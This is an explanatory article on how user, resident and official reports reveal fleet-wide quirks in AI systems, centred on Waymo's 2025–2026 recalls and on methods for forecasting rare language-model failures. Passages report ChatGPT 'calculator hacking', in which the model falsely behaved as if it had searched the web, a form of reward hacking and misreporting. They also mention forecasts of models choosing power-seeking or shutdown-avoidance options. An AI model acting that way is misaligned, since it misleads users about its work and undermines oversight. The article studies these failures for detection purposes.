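# Finding fleet-wide behavioral quirks in AI systems from user reports

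## What is a fleet-wide quirk, and why can one report matter?

A fleet-wide quirk is an unintended behavior that recurs in many copies of one AI system because all the copies run the same learned software. For example, a robotaxi might drive past a sign that closes a freeway ramp, and the company's other robotaxis would do the same at a similar sign. Another example is a chatbot that falsely claims to have searched the web when many different people ask it similar things. Developers test these systems before release, but riders, pedestrians, police officers and ordinary users are often the first to notice such behavior.

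Engineers use the term policy for learned software that turns inputs, such as camera images or a typed question, into actions, such as steering or an answer. The developer, such as a robotaxi company or an AI lab, trains the policy, copies it and occasionally replaces it with a new release. All deployed copies of one policy make up a fleet. In a robotaxi fleet, each copy is a car. A single chatbot model answers millions of people in separate conversations, or sessions, and each session counts as a copy.

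Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In September its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). These figures give a rough idea of exposure, the number of occasions on which a quirk could have appeared. But a quirk at closed freeway ramps can appear only when a car comes to one, so its exposure is the number of times cars have come to a closed ramp.

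Developers learn about quirks through formal monitoring and through reports. Formal monitoring is measurement the developer plans in advance: test suites, A/B tests (which give different versions to different users and compare the results), releases that start with a small part of the fleet, and searches of the fleet's logs. A report is any account of a behavior from outside those measurements, such as a complaint, a forum post, a news item or a letter from a school district. Most reports don't lead to a finding. A signal is a pattern in reports that is strong enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't yet prove that a quirk exists.

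### A fault in one car and a behavior in all of them

A quirk in a driving policy is present in every car that runs the policy, including cars that have never shown it. Many mechanical faults, by contrast, belong to one car. A cracked brake hose is dangerous, but a mechanic can replace it, and the next car may be sound. Even a bad production batch affects only a limited set of cars.

Waymo's recalls in 2026 illustrate the difference. In a recall, a company formally notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, of a safety defect and its remedy, which for a robotaxi is usually a software update. In June Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven into closed freeway construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. The regulator said all of the recalled cars had the defect, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls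 thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. In both cases a limited number of incidents led to a remedy for thousands of cars.

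Human drivers make more varied mistakes than the cars in a robotaxi fleet. One driver rolls through stop signs and another brakes late, though many will make the same error at a badly marked junction. A witness who sees one taxi driver ignore a ramp closure learns something about that driver but very little about the city's other drivers. The same observation of a robotaxi is evidence about the whole fleet, because the other cars would process a similar scene in the same way. NHTSA (2025) used this reasoning when it judged, after a single press report about a school bus and some discussion with Waymo, that similar incidents had probably happened before.

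Researchers study a broader form of the problem under the name algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. One unusual situation can make the algorithm fail for all of them at once, just as one pathogen can destroy a whole crop of similar plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can also do harm in ordinary conditions. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each from the same pool, one after the other. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a common ranking that is more accurate. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the common ranking whatever the other does, yet the two firms would hire better people on average if both used their own rankings. The harm falls on the firm that hires second, because it must take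 the next name on the same list, while an independent ranking might not repeat that list's errors.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where the same person gets a bad outcome from every system they encounter. It measures this by dividing the observed share of people whom all the systems fail by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose two systems each fail 10% of people. If their failures were independent, both would fail 1% of people, so an observed figure of 5% gives a ratio of 5. Two exact copies that respond identically to identical inputs would fail the same 10%, giving a ratio of 10, the highest possible at those failure rates.

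In that paper, Bommasani and colleagues tested systems that share only some components. Models trained for different tasks on the same data generally failed on the same people more often than models trained on separate samples did. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results, and in the image experiments failures overlapped most among models trained from scratch. Partial sharing therefore doesn't reliably predict shared failure. A fleet is much simpler because its copies share the entire policy.

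Some of this correlation also exists between models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third of cases expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies made them. A report about one lab's chatbot is therefore also weak evidence about its competitors' chatbots. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to total welfare in the hiring market it models. But that conclusion concerns the average quality of matches, which can be high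 even when every copy of a system makes the same rare mistake.

### Why a quirk does not appear everywhere at once

Copies that run the same policy do not all misbehave at the same time, because the policy responds to its inputs and those inputs differ between copies. All the cars in Waymo's June recall had the defect, but it could not appear in a car that spent the week on city streets.

Other things vary besides place. A developer may send a new release to part of the fleet first, so that two neighboring cars run different versions for a while. Chatbots differ in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything, and in settings such as a faster or more deliberate mode. They also run on different hardware, and small differences in how chips carry out calculations can occasionally change an answer. A chatbot also usually draws its words at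 random from a range of likely ones, so a user may see a quirk once, then repeat the same question and get a normal reply.

A slice is a part of the fleet's use that a developer singles out by version, place, setting or hardware in order to compare rates. Rates can differ greatly between slices. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT across releases of the GPT-5 series. The rate of a given misbehavior often varied more within one release than between that release and the next. The researchers acknowledge that changes made mid-release, such as to system prompts, complicate the comparison, but to a user those changes are part of the product. A developer who fails to reproduce a reported behavior on a dozen copies has therefore not refuted the report, because all of those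 copies may lie outside the slice in which the quirk occurs.

Another difficulty is that some strange behavior does not come from the policy. One misbehavior in the OpenAI study, "calculator hacking", does come from it. From GPT-5.1 on, ChatGPT sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. Williams and colleagues class this as reward hacking, meaning a shortcut that earns credit in training without doing what the developer wanted. If the search tool had instead broken and returned empty pages, and the model had answered anyway, the user would have seen almost the same thing, an answer that seems to rest on a search but does not. Similarly, a robotaxi that stops in the middle of a junction may be following its policy, or it may have an outdated map or a lost data connection.

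Learned quirks and faults in the surrounding software can both recur across a fleet, but they spread differently and need different fixes. A learned quirk is present in every car or session that runs the same policy, and removing it may take new training or new instructions. A software fault is present wherever that software is used, perhaps in one data center or one city's map, and an engineer may be able to fix it in an afternoon. Riders and users can't tell which kind of problem they have encountered and shouldn't be expected to, and a report is just as useful if it doesn't identify the cause.

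### How likely are tests and users to catch a quirk?

Suppose that a quirk appears on any one occasion with probability p. A single test then misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of the tests shows the quirk is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A developer can use the same expression to judge how reassuring a clean result is. If n tests have found nothing, the rate p could still be above zero. The usual convention is to set the upper bound at the rate that would give a clean run only a 5% chance, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the left side is very close to e^(−pn), so pn is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

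Reports depend on two further quantities. If N is the exposure and r is the chance that somebody reports an occurrence, the expected number of reports is:

N × p × r

In an invented example that combines these formulas, a chatbot has a quirk that appears in 1 of every 100,000 answers. Its developer runs 10,000 tests before release. After release, the chatbot gives ten million answers a day, and users report 1 in every 1,000 occurrences of the quirk.

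| Quantity in the invented example | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 10,000 tests show the quirk | 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 | about 9.5% |
| Upper bound on the rate after 10,000 clean tests | 3 / 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing the quirk | 3 / 0.00001 | about 300,000 |
| Occurrences a day after release | 10,000,000 × 0.00001 | 100 |
| Reports a day | 100 × 0.001 | 0.1, or one every ten days |

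The developer will most likely see a clean test run, which rules out very little. The result is still compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 occurrences a day, thirty times the true number. Meanwhile, users encounter the quirk a hundred times on the first day. Each report represents about a thousand occurrences on average, nearly all of them unreported. Reports also arrive irregularly, so even with an average of one every ten days, there is a 5% chance that a whole month passes without any.

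Robotaxi fleets have far less exposure. Waymo recently provided 51,000 rides a day in California. At that volume, a quirk that appeared on 1 ride in 100,000 would occur about once every two days. If people reported only 1 occurrence in 1,000, the first report would take more than five years on average. Reports can reveal rare robotaxi quirks only if r is much higher than in the chatbot example. It probably is for conspicuous behavior, since people on a public street can see the car and some can film it.

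### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The first formula treats tests as independent draws from the same mix of situations that users bring, but real quirks cluster in particular situations. In the invented example, the overall rate of 1 in 100,000 might come entirely from one spreadsheet add-on that accounts for 1 in 10,000 uses and triggers the quirk in one answer in ten. Suppose the developer's 10,000 tests consist of 100 prompts drawn from ordinary use, each run 100 times. The chance that any of those prompts comes from the add-on is about 1%, so the chance of seeing the quirk falls from 9.5% to about 1%. If the developer wrote the prompts by hand and never thought of the add-on, the chance is zero, however often the tests run.

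Clustering has the opposite effect on reports, because someone who works with that add-on all day will see the quirk repeatedly and may be able to say exactly what triggers it. One such user can help an investigator more than many people who each saw something odd once.

So a rate means little unless it comes with a description of the situations it applies to. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive answers under an artificial but exactly specified distribution of prompts. Their estimates changed substantially when the distribution changed, and they warn readers not to treat the estimates as rates in real use.

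The reporting probability r is even less stable than p. It depends on whether anyone can see the behavior, whether it annoys or frightens them, and whether they know where to complain. A car that drives past children leaving a school bus meets all three conditions. Calculator hacking probably has a low r, because a user who receives a correct sum has little reason to wonder how the model got it. News coverage can also raise r overnight without changing p. A developer therefore cannot recover p by dividing the number of reports by N and r, and statistical tests can only partly make up for not knowing r.

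### Can developers forecast rare failures from small tests?

Running a few hundred thousand tests for every conceivable quirk is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from fewer tests. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI lab Anthropic. An ordinary test records whether a model misbehaved. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is how often the prompt would produce the unwanted behavior over many sampled answers. A prompt that fails to extract dangerous instructions 99 times may succeed on the hundredth, but a test that samples it once will usually record it as harmless.

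The forecast rests on how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. The worst prompt in a thousand is usually worse than the worst in a hundred. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, gives reason to expect that the top scores will lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the size of the deployment. From there they can compute the chance of at least one failure among n different prompts:

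1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This generalizes the detection formula above, which assumed the same p on every occasion. It also shows how small risks add up. In the experiments, the total risk could be high even when no single prompt was especially dangerous.

The forecasts were useful but rough. In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. When they predicted the risk from the single worst prompt, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Low forecasts are a concern because they make a model seem safer than it is. They also generated 100,000 system prompts that gave a model roles in sales, medicine and other fields, and forecast how likely the model was to choose options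 such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown under the worst of those prompts. These forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, which in the invented example is the difference between 100 occurrences a day and 10 or 1,000. Jones and colleagues did not extrapolate to deployments more than a thousand times larger than the test, and they drew test and deployment prompts from the same source. A fit to ten data points is sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test. The fit also doesn't account for users starting to do something new with the model.

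OpenAI's method deals with part of that problem by starting from real use. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, had a new model write a replacement and counted how often the replacements contained misbehavior. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, where the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. The main cause appears to have been a mismatch between the simulated environment and the live one. So even a known quirk can be twenty times as common as a careful forecast suggests if the test setup differs from the product in a way that affects the quirk.

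Scale also remains an obstacle. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to produce a failure that occurs once in 10 million; by the detection formula, the chance is again about 9.5%. Several newer methods try to overcome this with searches that are more targeted than random sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for example, describes sampling from a deliberately less safe version of a model, in which harmful answers are common, and then correcting the count mathematically for the original. Eshra and colleagues move step by step toward more extreme answers and need as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate.

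These methods all require someone to define the behavior beforehand so that a program can recognize it. OpenAI's simulation is more open, because an automated audit also searches the simulated conversations for kinds of misalignment that nobody has listed. In a retrospective check, that audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. But this is one success with a fairly common quirk, and the study set its threshold for detecting new misbehavior at about 3 in 100,000 conversations. The quirk in the invented example is a third as common as that and would still occur a hundred times a day. A user who encounters it can report it without a definition or a large sample.

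## What have riders, neighbors and city workers noticed about robotaxis?

A robotaxi rider sees one trip from the inside, while a nearby resident may see the cars in the same parking lot every night. Police officers, firefighters and road crews encounter the cars in unusual situations that tests are less likely to cover, such as a closed lane or a house fire. None of these people can see what the car detected or how the rest of the fleet behaves. Their reports can establish that something happened, but the developer usually has to find out why.

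### Riders

A rider can call support from inside the car, complain in the app or post a video. Calls and app complaints are the easiest for a developer to investigate, because it knows which car the rider was in and can find a precise record of the trip in its logs, even if the complaint is vague.

In a case reported in January 2025, Mike Johns was taking a Waymo to the airport in the Phoenix area when the car began driving in circles around a parking lot. Johns filmed the laps while talking to a support agent. Waymo later said that the loop had delayed him by about five minutes and that a routine software update had fixed the problem. That explanation leaves unclear whether the policy, the map or the route planning was at fault. Johns couldn't tell either, and he couldn't know whether other cars were circling other lots. But his video showed the car repeating the same wrong maneuver in one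 place, which rules out most one-off explanations, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of the car.

### Residents

People who live near a robotaxi depot or a busy pickup spot can notice repetition that no rider would see, and they can complain to the company, the city or a local news station. In the summer of 2024, people living beside a San Francisco lot where Waymo parked its cars began waking up at night to honking. The empty cars had no riders to report it. One neighbor, the software engineer Sophia Tung, was already streaming video of the lot on YouTube, so anyone could check when the honking started and what the cars were doing.

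Waymo explained that it had recently added a feature that makes a car honk when another vehicle reverses too close to it. The feature worked well on city streets, but in a lot full of robotaxis backing in and out of spaces, the cars kept honking at each other. Waymo announced a software change in August, within weeks of the first complaints.

Each car worked as its designers intended, and the unintended honking appeared only when many cars running the same policy shared a small space. A developer tracking honks per mile on public roads would probably have seen nothing wrong. The neighbors couldn't know about the new feature, but they could report where and when the honking happened. Because it recurred there night after night, Waymo didn't have to search for the conditions that triggered it.

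### Firefighters, police and road workers

In 2023 San Francisco firefighters filed reports when robotaxis got in their way. By August the fire department had logged more than 50 incidents that year involving Waymo and Cruise, which has since stopped running robotaxis. Crews described cars that blocked fire engines, drove through warning tape or ran over hoses. City officials cited the logs when they argued against a rapid expansion of both services before the state's utilities commission, but the commission approved the expansion in August.

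Because a single department collected the reports, officials could count them and sort them by type. But crews wrote reports only when a robotaxi caused trouble, not when one pulled over properly, so officials could not calculate a failure rate from them. The reports also covered many kinds of situations and two companies' policies, and no single cause or fix applied to all of them.

Police officers see a different weakness when they direct traffic by hand. One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). An officer could report that the car obeyed and then moved, but only the car's sensor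 data could show that it had lost sight of the officer in between. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6 and filed the recall on November 19, so the public learned of this quirk after the fix.

Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that such situations are hard for robotaxis because driving is partly social. An officer who waves cars through a red light is temporarily overriding the usual rules, and human drivers rely on common sense to follow the officer's directions. Robotaxis also have to handle cases such as a passerby who directs traffic without authority. Developers can test some of these situations in advance, but officers will keep encountering variations nobody thought to test.

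Road workers know exactly when they closed a lane and how they placed the cones. These details help investigators, since a small gap between two cones might explain why a car drove through. A worker would normally tell a supervisor, who might tell the highway agency or the police, and details can get lost at each step. Workers also can't tell whether a car failed to detect their cones or detected them and drove on anyway, a difference that mattered in Waymo's closed-freeway cases.

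### The closed construction zones of spring 2026

Waymo's recall filings are the fullest record of these cases. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in June and amended in July, lists 13 events. Waymo's November filing added 11 more, according to Rivers and to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

| Date in 2026 | Events | What the cars did |
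|---|---|---|
| April 11 | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| April 19 | 5 | The same, also in Phoenix |
| May 18 | 7 | Drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 9 | 3 | Entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed |

Waymo did not say in its June filing who first reported any of the 13 events. According to the filing, Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began reviewing the six Phoenix events on April 20, the day after five of them happened. The other happened on April 11 and went nine days without a committee review, though Waymo may not have known about it earlier. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them.

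A month later, seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area, which would have looked to a bystander like the Phoenix problem again. Waymo's explanation was partly different from the one for Phoenix, where the cars had not recognized the closure signs. According to the filing, the policy in the Bay Area had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better sign recognition would not help a car that detects a closure and enters it to avoid another hazard.

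Elliot Slade, a rider in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). On May 19 Slade posted a video on X and wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and that police had "chased" it, according to *Waymo recalls 4k robotaxis to stop them driving into construction zones*. Waymo offered Slade three free rides, as The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* also reports.

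This was a good report by most standards. It came within about a day and included video, and the police had seen the car too. But it probably wasn't what alerted Waymo, because the Field Safety Committee met about the Bay Area events the day Slade posted the video, and Slade could have known about only one of the seven. Waymo must have learned about the others some other way, perhaps from its logs, remote staff or the police. The video mainly gave the public a vivid account a month before the recall.

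The committee again restricted freeway driving on May 19. Waymo's Safety Board, which reviewed the problem after the committee, asked for more data on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8. NHTSA's letter of June 17, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), still described the remedy as under development, but according to the amended filing, Waymo had begun installing new software on June 16. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be inside one. By June 29, every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

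The software fix began to reach the cars 66 days after the first Phoenix event and 29 days after the Bay Area events. The restriction took only a day and kept the cars out of situations where the quirk would appear, though the quirk remained in the policy.

News accounts disagree about how many vehicles Waymo recalled, mainly because they mix up the June and November recalls. The June filing gives 3,871, the number of cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. The November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles with either the fifth- or sixth-generation system, according to Rivers. The Machine Record, an online register of AI incidents, notes a press report that gave 3,871 for November, but that is the June figure.

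### California's freeway order and the November recalls

On November 6 a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars conducting a traffic break. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, officers turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them, often so that a crew can clear debris ahead. The robotaxi drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that another driver filmed the attempt, and the clip spread widely.

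Five days later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety," mainly because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The traffic break contributed to the decision, a DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Before its cars can return, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The company also stopped its driverless freeway rides in other states.

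The DMV also cited a November 5 incident in which three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The recall filing lists an incident with three cars on November 9. These may be two separate incidents, or one of the dates may be wrong. The DMV's order came six days after the first date and two days after the second.

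Waymo already knew about the closed-lane problem when the clip spread. On November 6, the day of the traffic break, it released an update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing Wilkins quotes. Work on the update must have begun earlier, since it would have taken time to write and test. But three more cars entered closed lanes on November 9, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the closed-lane recall ten days later.

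Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a company spokesperson described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and said Waymo "took public feedback seriously". The company says it provides more than half a million trips a week, so the 11 events between October 1 and November 9 amount to fewer than 1 in 250,000 trips. But most of those trips never came near a closed freeway lane, and the failure rate among those that did must have been much higher. "Isolated" is also misleading, because the cars share a policy. Five cars made similar mistakes on one day in the spring and seven did on another, which suggests that several of them had come upon similar closures.

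The autumn events also raise doubts about the June remedy. All the recalled cars had the new software by June 29, yet Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again in October. The update may have reduced the problem without removing it, or the new events may have had another cause. To find out, a developer would need to compare how often cars entered closed lanes, per closure encountered, before and after the update. The date on an October report of a car in a closed lane would have been useful evidence for Waymo, because it shows that the event happened after the fix.

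The traffic-break clip was easy for a regulator to use because it showed a robotaxi and patrol cars on an identifiable road, and officers could confirm what had happened. It didn't show why the car tried to pass or that the incident was part of a wider pattern, since the person filming had no way to know about the other closed-lane events in Waymo's count.

### Quirks that feel normal from the back seat

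Riders are unlikely to notice quirks that don't make a trip unpleasant. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A rider looking at a phone would have felt an ordinary stop and start. Similarly, a rider might not notice that a car had smoothly passed a ramp closure sign until they saw the machinery.

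Some quirks might even please riders. A car that stops in a bike lane to drop a rider at the door saves them a walk, and a cyclist who has to swerve around it is more likely to complain than the rider. When cars have no passengers, like those in the San Francisco lot, only people outside are there to notice what they do.

Riders and bystanders may not notice other quirks. If a driving policy brakes half a second late whenever a low sun is behind a traffic light, each stop may still look safe to them. The developer could find the delay by comparing braking times across thousands of logged stops, but it would have to think to look for it.

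## How did Waymo's robotaxis come to pass stopped school buses, and who noticed?

In 2025 Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The company found a cause in its software, fixed it less than two months after the first event it traced to that cause, and issued a recall, but the cars kept passing stopped buses. Waymo, two school districts and two federal agencies have all described these events, so readers can compare what the company saw in its own data with what outsiders saw.

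American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, which is a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side. While the lights flash and the arm is out, drivers in either direction generally have to stop and stay stopped. Some buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper so children walk far enough ahead for the bus driver to see them.

### A television report and a school district's count

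On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its left side. On the way it passed the crossing control arm, close to students who were getting off, and then the stop arm. That month a local television station, WXIA-TV, aired a video of a Waymo passing a stopped bus, as Wessling reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (2025).

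NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17 based on one report, the news item. It had received no complaints from the public. The agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving roughly two million miles a week.

Evidence from Austin soon supported the regulator's guess. On November 20, lawyers for the Austin Independent School District (ISD) wrote to Waymo about 19 cases of its cars passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one case, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a Waymo drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district had video because its buses carry cameras.

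Five of the 19 cases came after November 5, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. The district then demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

### The cause Waymo found

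Waymo explained the problem in the recall report it filed with NHTSA on December 10. The driving software includes features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. This is usually sensible, since a robotaxi blocking a city bus in a narrow street should move. Waymo says the software had these features before August but did not show the behavior described in the recall.

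The release dated August 20 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a failure went as follows:

1. The car slowed or stopped for a school bus that had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the car was yielding, its software concluded from the new predictions that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The car drove on to get out of the way, although the bus's signals were still active.

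Waymo did not say what was wrong with the new predictions. Perhaps the software more often predicted that a stopped bus would pull away, which would make a car waiting in front of the bus look like an obstacle.

The failure therefore occurred only when an old feature and a new prediction method were combined around a stopped school bus. Engineers who tested the new method on ordinary traffic could have seen an improvement and had no reason to check how it handled school buses. The honking in the San Francisco lot had a similar cause.

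After Waymo's fix, its cars no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying put for a bus with active signals. The same update included other improvements to the cars' behavior around school buses, so an outsider who saw fewer violations afterward could not tell which change had helped.

### Eleven weeks from the first known event to the recall

The dates below come mainly from Waymo's recall report, with those of the regulator and the school district added.

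| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| September 22 | A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on; Waymo later identifies this as the first known event |
| September 25 | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the defect |
| October | Engineers study a rise in bus-passing events, find the cause and write a fix |
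| October 17 | NHTSA opens its evaluation |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release the fix outside the normal schedule |
| November 5 | The fix starts to reach the cars; Waymo writes to the Austin district |
| November 14 | Last of the 12 citations |
| November 17 | All affected cars have the fix |
| November 20 | The Austin district reports 19 cases |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
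| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's first known event has the same date as the one in Atlanta, but they may be separate events. The recall report doesn't name a city and describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA described one that stopped. If they were separate, the quirk appeared at least twice that day, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet.

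Waymo completed the fix 56 days after that first event. Its chronology mentions no restriction on the cars in the meantime, but in the construction-zone cases of 2026 the company quickly restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. A company loses some longer trips when it keeps its robotaxis off the freeway. Taking them off the streets at school hours would have meant giving up the morning and evening rush in every city with school buses.

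The dates also help explain the dispute over the November 5 letter. Waymo began installing the fix that day and took twelve days to reach every car, so some of the five later violations may have involved cars still running the old software. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The complaint about speed was fair, given the evidence the district had. Checking whether the updates worked as intended would require matching each recording to the software version on that car, and only Waymo knew the versions. Waymo could have avoided some of the confusion by telling the district how many of its Austin cars had the update.

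Outside pressure probably influenced the decision to recall more than it influenced the fix. Waymo's committee approved the fix three weeks before the district's letter. But on November 24, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving during school hours, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later.

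### Reports that the August release cannot explain

The August release does not seem to have caused every violation, because the reports began before it and continued after every car had the fix. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) says that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, which suggests that at least one Waymo passed a bus three months before the release.

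Austin's count may also include violations from before the release reached most cars in mid-September. At 1.5 a week, 19 violations take about 13 weeks, which puts the start in late August. The average doesn't show how many violations happened in those first weeks, and a few cars may have received the release early. But Waymo's account also suggests there were earlier cases. It says its engineers found the defect while studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the stop arm out, which implies that some cars were already doing so before the increase.

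Waymo linked 12 of the citations to the defect, so at least seven of Austin's 19 cases are not on its list. Police may not have issued citations in those cases, or Waymo may have attributed some of them to a different cause.

The violations continued after November 17. Blad reports that on December 19 an Austin bus camera recorded a Waymo moving through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to a bus with its stop arm out. By late January the district had documented 23 cases, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot issue regulations, had opened its own investigation.

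NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these incidents in detail. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth passenger vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, followed by one more passenger vehicle.

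The car stopped and stayed stopped until a person gave it a wrong answer, so the priority-vehicle defect does not appear in this sequence. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported the case under the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause. Investigators will presumably also want to know why the car needed to ask about a bus with strobing lights, and why one mistaken reply was enough to make it drive on.

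The agent's mistake is not a quirk, since another agent might have answered correctly. But if the policy lets a car drive on after a single "No", every car in the fleet may do so when an agent is wrong. Possible fixes, both unrelated to the November update, are a second check by another agent or a rule that the car stays stopped while its own cameras still show an extended stop arm.

School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo has been working with the Austin district on tests with school buses to learn more about the lighting patterns of stop arms. This suggests that the cars, or the people advising them, sometimes have trouble reading the signals, which may be another cause.

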